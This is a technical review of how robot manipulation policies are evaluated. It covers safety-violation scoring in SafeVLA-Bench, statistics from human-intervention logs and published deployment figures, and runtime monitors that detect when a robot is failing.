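Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, add safety scores to LIBERO and RoboCasa365 without changing the tasks, the policies or the success checkers. Their software records forces and movements during each run and afterwards checks eight conditions:

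| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Force at any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of objects that aren't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint of the arm | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None |

Each task uses only the conditions that make sense for it, which number between three and seven. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot slides a wine bottle into a rack, because the bottle must tilt.

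Fan and colleagues write the conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a measured quantity behaves over time. If f(t) is the largest contact force at time t and the run lasts until T, the force condition is

G[0,T] (f(t) < 200 N).

G means that the statement in brackets must hold at every moment. That statement can limit a requirement to part of the time. The tilt condition, for instance, requires the tilt to be below 15° whenever the robot is carrying the object.

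This notation gives a margin as well as a pass or fail result. For the force condition, the margin ρ is the smallest value of 200 − f(t) during the run. A run that peaks at 150 N has a margin of +50 N, and one that peaks at 230 N has a margin of −30 N. A run counts as safe if none of its margins is negative.

Margins in newtons, degrees and millimetres can't be compared directly, so the team converts them into a severity index from 0 to 1. For a condition with limit τ, they choose an anchor s, a level that they consider clearly severe. The severity of a violation is

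d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|).

For contact force, τ is 200 N and s is 400 N. A peak of 201 N has a margin of −1 N, so d = 1/200 = 0.005. A peak of 500 N has a margin of −300 N, which gives 300/200 = 1.5, and the formula caps this at 1. A yes-or-no check would treat the two runs the same. But because of the cap, peaks of 400 N and 500 N both score 1.

A run's score is the severity of its worst violation. Suppose the run with the 201 N peak also pushed a nearby salt shaker 8 mm. The limit for movement is 5 mm and the anchor is 10 mm, so this violation scores (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. It is the run's worst violation, so the run also scores 0.6. A policy's index is the average score of all its runs, with safe runs counting as 0.

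### How often successful runs are unsafe

The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all runs that complete the task but break a safety condition. Fan and colleagues measured it for 18 policies on LIBERO, with 800 runs each, and for nine policies on 18 single-skill tasks in RoboCasa365, with 900 runs each.

Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe, counting failures as well as successes. On RoboCasa365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a condition. The two ranges have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The following table gives both kinds of figure for some of the policies:

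| Policy | Success | Unsafe, all runs | Success but unsafe, all runs | Unsafe, successful runs | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO* | | | | | |
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 16% | 0.174 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 22% | 0.147 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17% | 0.104 |
| *RoboCasa365* | | | | | |
| π0 | 32.4% | 55.9% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 48.8% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
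| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

The success-but-unsafe rate is a poor way to rank policies, because a policy that often fails can have a low rate. OpenVLA has the lowest rate on LIBERO partly for this reason. On RoboCasa365, π0 has the lowest rate but the highest severity index. The share of successful runs that are unsafe is a fairer measure. It is nearly the same for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, although Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds almost twice as often.

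Failures are worse still. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke a condition, compared with 22% of successful ones.

The typical violation depends on the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, the most common one is pushing other objects aside. On RoboCasa365, the robot exceeds the general force limit in 40% of runs and tilts the carried object too far in 47% of the runs where the tilt limit applies. Force violations typically last one control step (50 ms) on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa365, but once an object has moved or tilted too far, it usually stays that way for a second or more.

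Some tasks may make violations hard to avoid. In the RoboCasa365 task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy violated a condition. The policies may all make the same avoidable mistake, or the task may require contact that the conditions forbid. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, so an engineer would have to look at the runs.

Many violations are avoidable, at least in LIBERO-Spatial. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by the π0.5 policy. The two runs in each pair started from the same state, but one was safe and the other unsafe. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe runs. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training attempts, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone could not have shown which run to prefer, because both runs in each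 pair succeeded.

### Do the limits measure safety?

The 200 N limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard a robot working alongside people may press against different parts of the body. But the simulated kitchens contain no people. Pressing on a worktop with 201 N may do no damage, while a much smaller force could break a wine glass. Fan and colleagues accept that their limits are stand-ins and that meeting them doesn't certify that a robot is safe.

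They recalculated the results with other limits to see how much depends on the choice:

| Limits | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Movement of other objects 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, movement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 2.4% | 19.0% |

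On LIBERO, the problem nearly disappears when all the limits are loose, so its size depends heavily on strict limits. On RoboCasa365, about a fifth of successes remain unsafe even with all the limits loose, which is much stronger evidence than LIBERO provides that policies are rough when they complete tasks.

In another check, the team excluded very short forces by counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps. Even then, 10% to 22% of runs by the fifteen LIBERO policies were still unsafe, as were 26% to 46% of successes on RoboCasa365.

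Rankings are less sensitive to the limits than the percentages are. Under six moderate changes to the limits, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84. That average is somewhat high because the new limit changed no values in about a third of the comparisons, and without those it is 0.75. Raising the force limit to 500 N changed which policy was safest, or created a tie for first place, in all four LIBERO suites and on RoboCasa365. The scores are precise enough to separate careful policies from rough ones, but not to identify the safest one.

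The measured forces also depend on the simulator's accuracy. MuJoCo calculates contact once per step, so the height of a brief force peak depends partly on the engine. In one of the two LIBERO runs with a contact error, Zhou and colleagues found that MuJoCo gave a force of 412 N between a mug and part of a microwave, with an overlap of 242.8 mm, while the engine's own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. SafeVLA-Bench would give such a contact the maximum severity of 1. These errors seem to be rare on LIBERO, but SimuGuard looks for objects that suddenly speed up, so it could miss a false force that moves nothing.

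In a small test on a real SO-101 arm, SmolVLA attempted 40 pick-and-place runs, and one of the researchers labelled the videos for two of the eight conditions. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. In all four, the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box. The sample is too small to give a useful rate, but it shows that unsafe successes also happen outside simulation.

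### Other safety benchmarks

Like Fan and colleagues' method, SafeManip adds safety checks to existing RoboCasa365 tasks, but it reports only whether a run broke each rule, so force peaks of 201 N and 500 N would count the same. VLA-Arena has 170 tasks of its own, including five groups devoted to safety. It sums a safety cost over the whole run, so a long, mild violation can score the same as a short, severe one. The severity index instead records only the worst moment.

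OopsieVerse comes closest to measuring actual harm. It converts impacts, heat and spilled liquid into damage, gives each object a health score from 0 to 100, and counts a task as safely completed only if every object stays above 95. This requires extra software in the simulator and damage parameters set by hand for each object. With those parameters, the same knock can count as serious for a glass and trivial for a saucepan, whereas a single 200 N limit applies equally to both.

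## What do intervention logs say about a robot's reliability?

A robot at work usually has no system for checking whether it succeeded, so the best record of its reliability is often an intervention log. Any rate calculated from such a log depends on both the robot and the person supervising it, because the person decides when to step in.

### Three ways to count takeovers

Engineers can calculate three measures from the same log:

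- The takeover share is the share of episodes in which a person took control at least once.
- The time between takeovers is the time the policy spent in control, divided by the number of takeovers.
- The human control share is the share of working time during which a person controlled the robot.

These measures can rank two robots differently. In an invented log, robots A and B each do five jobs of ten minutes:

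| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | One takeover, 30 seconds | Four takeovers, 6 minutes in total |
| Job 2 | One takeover, 30 seconds | None |
| Job 3 | One takeover, 30 seconds | None |
| Jobs 4 and 5 | None | None |
| Takeover share | 60% | 20% |
| Time between takeovers | 16.2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Human control share | 3% | 12% |

Robot B looks better on the first measure and robot A on the other two. If the person had controlled robot B for a single six-minute stretch, its time between takeovers would have risen to 44 minutes. B would then have looked better on that measure too, although the person would have done the same amount of work.

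The right measure depends on how the robot is staffed. If nobody is nearby, any takeover is a problem, so the takeover share is the most useful. If one person looks after ten robots, the human control share better reflects the workload. None of the three measures shows how long a robot waited for help, so a log should record that time separately.

### What a takeover hides

As in the cup episode, a takeover prevents us from knowing whether the policy would have failed without help, a problem statisticians call censoring. Takeovers also make the results depend on the operator. Suppose a robot hesitates in 20 of 100 runs and would fail in 5 of those 20. An operator who steps in at every hesitation takes over in 20% of runs. With the same robot, an operator who waits until it is clearly in trouble might take over in only 6%.

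The simplest correction is to report a range, as with the contact errors in RoboTwin. Suppose that in 100 runs the robot finishes 85 without help and fails 3 without help, while a person takes over in the other 12. Without any takeovers, the policy would have succeeded in 85% to 97% of these runs. Leaving out the 12 runs gives 85 out of 88, or 96.6%, which is probably too high because people tend to take over when a run is going badly. Standard survival analysis has the same problem if it treats takeovers as ordinary censoring, which assumes that the interrupted runs were no more likely to fail than the others.

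A team can narrow the range by experiment. When the operator wants to step in and nothing dangerous or expensive is at stake, a computer can decide at random whether the operator should wait. If the robot is left alone in 6 of the 12 runs and finishes 4 of those 6, the best estimate is that it would have finished 8 of the 12, for an overall success rate of 93%. With only six runs, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 88% to 96%. The method also can't cover the dangerous cases, which people most want to know about.

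Engineers can estimate what would have happened without a takeover by rebuilding the scene in simulation at the moment the human intervened and letting the policy continue. A 2020 safety report from Waymo, the self-driving car company, counted 47 collisions and other contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulations of this kind. For a robot arm, the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the simulator models contact between the gripper and the object, which is often the hardest part to get right.

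A second person can also review the video of each takeover without knowing which policy was running. This review and the logged reasons together let a team at least separate precautionary takeovers from rescues.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

A log without any takeovers doesn't prove that the takeover rate is zero. If the true rate per episode is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no takeover in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

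p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After seven episodes without an intervention, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the intervention rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%. A robot that needs help in a third of its episodes would go seven episodes without help about 6% of the time.

| Episodes without a takeover | Upper 95% bound on the takeover rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
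| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 episodes, 3/n is a good approximation. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a takeover. If one takeover happens, the total rises to 473.

The formula assumes that each episode is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will meet, and that the robot doesn't change. Test episodes often break the first assumption. A camera that is well aligned on Monday helps every episode that day. Suppose the 299 episodes come in batches of about 30 and the correlation within a batch is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent episodes. The bound then rises from 1% to about 3.8%. Spreading the same number of episodes over more days, objects and operators would lower the bound.

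### Comparing two policies while the trials are running

Engineers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, rather than how good either is. If they run ten trials of each, test for a significant difference, and run ten more whenever they find none, each extra test gives them another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. With five evenly spaced tests, each designed to have a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, the overall chance of that error is about 14%.

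A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50.
2. After each pair of trials, the record consists of three numbers: the successes of the old policy, the successes of the new one, and the number of trials so far.
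3. Before testing starts, a computer works out which records justify stopping. It marks as many as it can while keeping the chance of a false verdict within a budget. In this example the budget grows by 0.1 percentage points per trial, which adds up to 5% after 50 trials. It has to hold for two equally good policies whatever their shared success rate.
4. The engineer runs trials until the record reaches one of the marked combinations or the trials run out.

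The team applied STEP to recorded trials on real robots to see when it would have stopped:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials needed with STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, in two mixes of scenes | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
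| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Large differences show up quickly, but a gap of eight or nine points was still unproven after 100 trials per policy, which is more than most robot papers run. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The reduction relative to a fixed batch can be much larger, as with the towel and the spill, but only when one policy is clearly better.

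Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded progress, for example half a point for completing three of six subtasks. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After the old policy scores r₀ and the new one r₁, both between 0 and 1, the total becomes

X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes X. The software adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, a success for the new policy against a failure for the old one multiplies X by 1.5, the reverse halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The new policy counts as better once X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error limit. At ξ = 0.5, that takes eight wins in a row.

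If the new policy is no better, the evidence X behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game and doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check X after every trial and stop at any point.

The team tested N-SCORE on recorded comparisons between a pretrained policy and one trained from scratch, with five tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The figures are total trials for both policies:

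| | Fixed batch | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and clearing up litter, comparing graded progress gave a conclusive result where comparing only success and failure did not. But higher average progress does not always mean more finished jobs. A policy that always gets halfway has a higher average than one that finishes a third of its runs and does nothing in the rest, yet it never completes the job. Graded scores are useful for choosing between versions during development, but an operator who only cares about finished jobs still needs success counts.

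N-SCORE accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a team could also score each episode by the share that the policy completed without human control. The operator shouldn't know which policy is running, because the scores would otherwise reflect the operator's trust in each policy as well as the policy's skill. Like the bound for clean episodes, both tests assume independent trials.

Ranking many policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and dividing a 5% error limit equally among them leaves about 0.1% for each. The method in *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns each settled pair's share of the error limit to the undecided pairs, and it allocates new trials to the policies where they are likely to help most. It can start from a ranking obtained in simulation. If the starting ranking is wrong, the method needs more trials,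 but its error rate doesn't rise. It needed up to 50% fewer real-robot trials than earlier tests with the same kind of guarantee.

### Records from working robots

Operators rarely publish logs that would support such calculations. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, released several sets of figures in 2026 about the G2, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. These figures are among the more detailed published, but they leave out the number of takeovers.

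The first set comes from a tablet factory in Nanchang, where the G2 moves tablets in and out of testing machines. In April, CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the formula above, the error rate could still be up to 0.13% per task, so the run is good evidence that the robot is reliable on a typical task. It is weak evidence about a whole week, because eight hours without an error are compatible with an error every 2.7 hours on average.

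Small differences in wording also matter when success rates are this high. AGIBOT's April announcement gives a success rate of "over 99.9%" in the version carried by the news agency AAP, but "over 99%" on AGIBOT's website. At about 3,000 tablets per shift, the first figure allows up to 3 failures per shift and the second up to 30. Both versions mention "minimal human intervention" without a number. They also put downtime below 4% over more than 140 hours, which could mean more than five hours of downtime.

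In June, AGIBOT broadcast six days of work at the same factory. AGIBOT (2026) counted 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99%. A Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), gives the same rate for 17,625 operations, which is AGIBOT's figure for the line's output. That rate would mean about six failures if it applies to the tasks, or about two if it applies to the operations. The report also says the robots needed no *continuous* human intervention, which doesn't rule out occasional help.

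Engineers fixed about 60 problems between the first deployment and the broadcast, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. Some were sensor errors that made robots collide, and others were lost commands. A list of these problems is more useful than the success rate to anyone planning a similar installation, because it shows what is likely to go wrong in the first months.

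A shop is less predictable than a production line. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a convenience store in Shanghai while it was open to customers. AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
| Fetching or delivering items | 369 |
| Restocking or checking shelves | 277 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
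| Preparing breakfast orders | 126 |

Greetings and customer service make up 39.5% of the total (Łysoń, 2026, *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*) and are hard to compare with handling objects. The total also counts only completed tasks, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts.

Four of the six robots passed AGIBOT's assessment. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). It had also thrown away a customer's food, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026). A robot that needed constant help could do well on all four criteria for passing, which the same article lists as time on duty, number of services, performance across the four shifts, and customer ratings.

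AGIBOT set a rule against relying on human demonstrations or manual adjustments in the shop, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), an interview with Ren Guanghui, who helps to lead AGIBOT's research. But AGIBOT has not published full, independently verified figures for interventions or downtime, as Łysoń notes, and TechSpot adds that it is unclear whether the robots had charging breaks or human help. AGIBOT has proposed its own measure, the "Worken", which relates acceptable work to the time a robot worked autonomously. It could fill part of this gap if AGIBOT published it with data on the takeovers behind it.

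An earlier figure from a Shanghai shop shows why the number of trials matters. *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业* (张, 2026) reports that the share of task sequences the G2 completed rose from 28.6% on the first day to a steady 85.7% after the fifth. These percentages match 2 and 6 out of 7, though the number of trials could also be a multiple of seven. If the final figure came from only seven trials, the true rate could have been as low as 48%. The robot's software also learns from its failures between shifts, so early and late runs don't measure the same system. Pooling them would understate the robot's current reliability, but the latest runs alone may be too few to estimate it.

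Other companies publish even less. Xiaomi ran two humanoid robots through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions but didn't disclose how many parts they sorted, according to Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*. Sixteen robot-hours without a malfunction are compatible with a rate of one every 5.3 robot-hours, and no one can calculate an error rate per part without a parts count. Neely, a consultant, advises buyers to ask for the exception log, which records how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. Buyers should also ask for the number of attempts and the working hours.

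### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have a much longer public record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published disengagement reports since January 2016, with data going back to 2014. Companies testing cars on public roads must list each time the self-driving mode ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. They must also report the miles driven and the cause of each disengagement.

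Newspapers used to rank companies by the miles per disengagement in these reports. In the reports for 2019, Baidu ranked above Waymo, with about 18,050 miles to Waymo's 13,200. But Baidu's figure came from only 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million. The 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure lies well inside that interval, so the data didn't show which company was better, even if both had counted disengagements the same way.

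Disengagement rates probably aren't comparable between companies, because each company judges for itself whether safety required a takeover, and one that tells its drivers to be careful may report more disengagements. The roads differ too, since a mile on an empty motorway is easier than a mile in central San Francisco. The measure can also encourage bad behaviour, since a company improves its score by testing on easy roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in. The self-driving companies Waymo and Cruise both criticised the measure publicly in early 2020.

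The reports also cover only testing, not miles driven in commercial driverless service, so they have the least data on the most advanced cars. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement reports with more frequent reports on system failures, and collecting data on stranded vehicles and hard braking. These events depend less on a test driver's judgment, so they are better suited to comparing companies. Robot operators could report similar data, such as dropped objects, emergency stops and minutes spent at a standstill.

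Still, every company in the California reports had to state both the number of takeovers and the distance driven, which most robot announcements don't do. Readers could therefore at least see how little data a ranking was based on.

### What the law requires robots to record

The main new rules for robots in Europe are in the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It contains two logging duties:

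- Machines must keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software that someone uploads after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload.
- Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. These data must be kept for one year.

Neither duty requires an intervention log in the sense used here. In the first, "intervention" appears to mean work on the machine's software, not a person steering the arm. The second covers software that performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes close. It would normally exclude a policy that picks up cups, and a takeover after a missed grasp. Both sets of data are for proving to authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules, so they won't produce public statistics.

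The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this requirement until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Rules for cars come closer to specifying what a robot log would need to record. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. The car must record the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or is overridden by the driver. A similar rule for robots would let researchers calculate all three takeover measures, though the logs still wouldn't show what the policy would have done without the intervention.

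## How does a monitor notice that a robot is failing?

A runtime monitor automates part of what a human supervisor does. At each step it computes a failure score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Recent monitors base their scores on four kinds of signal: how much the robot's planned movements disagree, how unfamiliar the situation is, the output of a classifier trained on failed runs, and the output of a vision-language model that processes the video.

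Researchers usually measure how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the alarm threshold is fixed, they often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Detection time is how far into a failed run the first alarm comes.

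### Disagreement between planned movements

A policy that predicts 50 steps but executes only 10 before predicting again has two plans for the next 40 steps. If the robot is on course, the plans should roughly agree.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel, and its first part, STAC, measures this agreement. A policy may sometimes plan to pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, so comparing two single plans can mislead. STAC samples many plans at each prediction and adds up the differences:

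η = D(P₁, Q₁) + D(P₂, Q₂) + …

Here P is the distribution of the overlapping actions in the old plans, Q is their distribution in the new ones, and D is a statistical distance between the two. Adding up the distances also catches slight but prolonged jitter. STAC needs data only from successful runs, which it uses to set its threshold.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies, which are smaller than VLAs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box of an unfamiliar size, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted steadily off course, because their successive plans still agreed.

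Sampling many plans is slow with a VLA. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore compare just one old plan with one new one. For each of the three coordinates of the gripper's position, they compute

average gap between the plans / distance covered by the new plan,

and then average the three results. A gap of 1 cm counts as 0.1 if the arm is about to move 10 cm, but as 0.5 if it is about to move 2 cm, where precision matters more. Each new value makes up only a tenth of a running average, so a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm.

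A monitor can also check whether the plans sampled at one moment agree with each other. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that adds up the entropy of the sampled actions over all steps of the chunk. Entropy is low when the samples form a few tight groups, such as "left" and "right", and high when they are scattered, whereas variance would be high in both cases.

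These signals can also be misleading. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a detector only on disagreement between chunks and the size of the movements. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC for telling failing moments from normal ones was 0.73 with π0-FAST, a variant of π0, but 0.31 with π0 itself, which is worse than guessing. π0-FAST often fails by swinging the arm about, while π0 often repeats the same failed grasp, and its plans agree each time.

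### Unfamiliar situations

A monitor can also measure how far a situation is from the policy's training data. Comparing raw images works poorly, since a new tablecloth changes many pixels without making the task harder. Most monitors instead compare internal features, which are the numbers the policy's network computes as it turns images into actions.

Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance:

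d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f is the list of current features, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they normally vary. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes ((f − μ)/σ)². A feature that is 0.3 away from its average scores 9 if σ is 0.1, but 0.09 if σ is 1. VLA-FAIL computes this distance for each step of the action chunk and keeps the largest value. It needs the policy's training data but no examples of failure.

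Other monitors train a network to recognise familiar features. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), includes a score from a network that learns the distribution of features in successful runs. In simulation, FAIL-Detect's candidate scores reached a best balanced accuracy of about 76% on average. FIPER trains a network on successful runs to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The score is the distance between their outputs, which tends to be small for familiar observations and large for new ones.

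Unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, three monitors based on image features flagged every successful run. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on LIBERO-Spatial tasks with changes like those in LIBERO-Plus, and 751 runs succeeded. A monitor that stopped the robot in every unfamiliar scene would have interrupted more successes than failures.

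FIPER raises an alarm only when both the situation is unfamiliar and the sampled actions are scattered. This prevents some false alarms but misses failures that show up in only one signal. VLA-FAIL instead raises an alarm if either of its scores is too high.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives:

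| Monitor | Plans sampled per prediction | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 32 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| FIPER's entropy score | 32 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Policy's training loss on its own actions | 32 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| VLA-FAIL, disagreement only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| VLA-FAIL, Mahalanobis distance only | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| VLA-FAIL, both | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

VLA-FAIL performs about as well as monitors that sample 32 plans, which is impressive because it adds at most 3 ms to each prediction. On average, though, disagreement alone does at least as well as the two signals combined, so the averages don't support the paper's conclusion that only the combination is reliable. The combination's main advantage is earlier detection, but that depends on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, it detected failures earlier than disagreement alone did for X-VLA, but not for π0.5. Both signals can also miss a failure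 when the robot steadily does the wrong thing, for example by ignoring its instruction.

### A classifier trained on failed runs

SAFE, introduced by Gu, Ju and colleagues in *SAFE* (2025), learns from both successful and failed runs what failure looks like in a VLA's internal features. In its simpler version, SAFE-MLP, a small network g turns the features e at each prediction into a number, the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the running total:

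s = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. SAFE-LSTM instead uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. Both versions only need each run to be labeled as a success or failure.

The main test was whether SAFE works on tasks that were not in its own training data. On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues trained it on seven tasks and held out three. The policies had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the held-out tasks were new to the monitor but not to them. The strongest baseline on average compares the current features with the most similar ones from earlier successes and failures. These are the AUROCs on held-out tasks:

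| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Most of SAFE's lead comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO-10 rows, SAFE-MLP is ahead by only about 0.01 on average. The baseline also had access to the failed runs, so this comparison shows how best to use failures but not whether a monitor needs them.

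Gu and colleagues also ran π0-FAST on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. SAFE-MLP again scored best on the held-out tasks. In their examples, the alarm came after the arm froze or an object slipped out of the gripper.

### A vision-language model that watches the video

In Sentinel's second part, a vision-language model judges whether the robot is failing from the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. This part needs no robot data. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for most tests. Given only a single image, GPT-4o flagged every run as a failure, but with video it raised no alarm on 91% of successful runs in the box task.

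GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. This is too slow to stop a collision but acceptable for a stalled robot, which STAC tends to miss. Where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, it and the vision-language model together caught 93%. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and the vision-language model caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm.

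Newer vision-language models are faster. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 runs. It took 2.3 seconds per check and reached 71% balanced accuracy. The paper's own detector, which reads internal features in about a millisecond, reached 84%. The test was rather strict for the vision-language model, because a single frame judged as a failure flagged the whole run. Requiring several such frames in a row might have prevented many false alarms.

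Training on robot data also helps. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates task progress from video. Fine-tuning on successes and failures from the test environment raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.92, matching SAFE. Each check took about half a second.

### When a detector learns which tasks are hard

Labeling whole runs takes little effort, but a detector trained on those labels can learn to recognize the task instead of the failure. Suppose task A fails in 90% of its runs and task B in 10%, with equally many runs of each. A detector that gives every run of A a high score and every run of B a low one has an AUROC of 0.90. It ignores what the robot does during the run, so it cannot tell a good run of task A from a bad one.

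Zhu and colleagues found signs of this problem. OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of runs with a moved camera but in only 27.5% of runs with a changed layout. A simple model given only the probable type of change, with no data on the robot's movements, reached an AUROC of 0.67. Another simple model using only the robot's actions scored 0.775 on held-out tasks. Adding the instruction to its inputs lowered this to 0.657, probably because the model learned which training tasks tended to fail.

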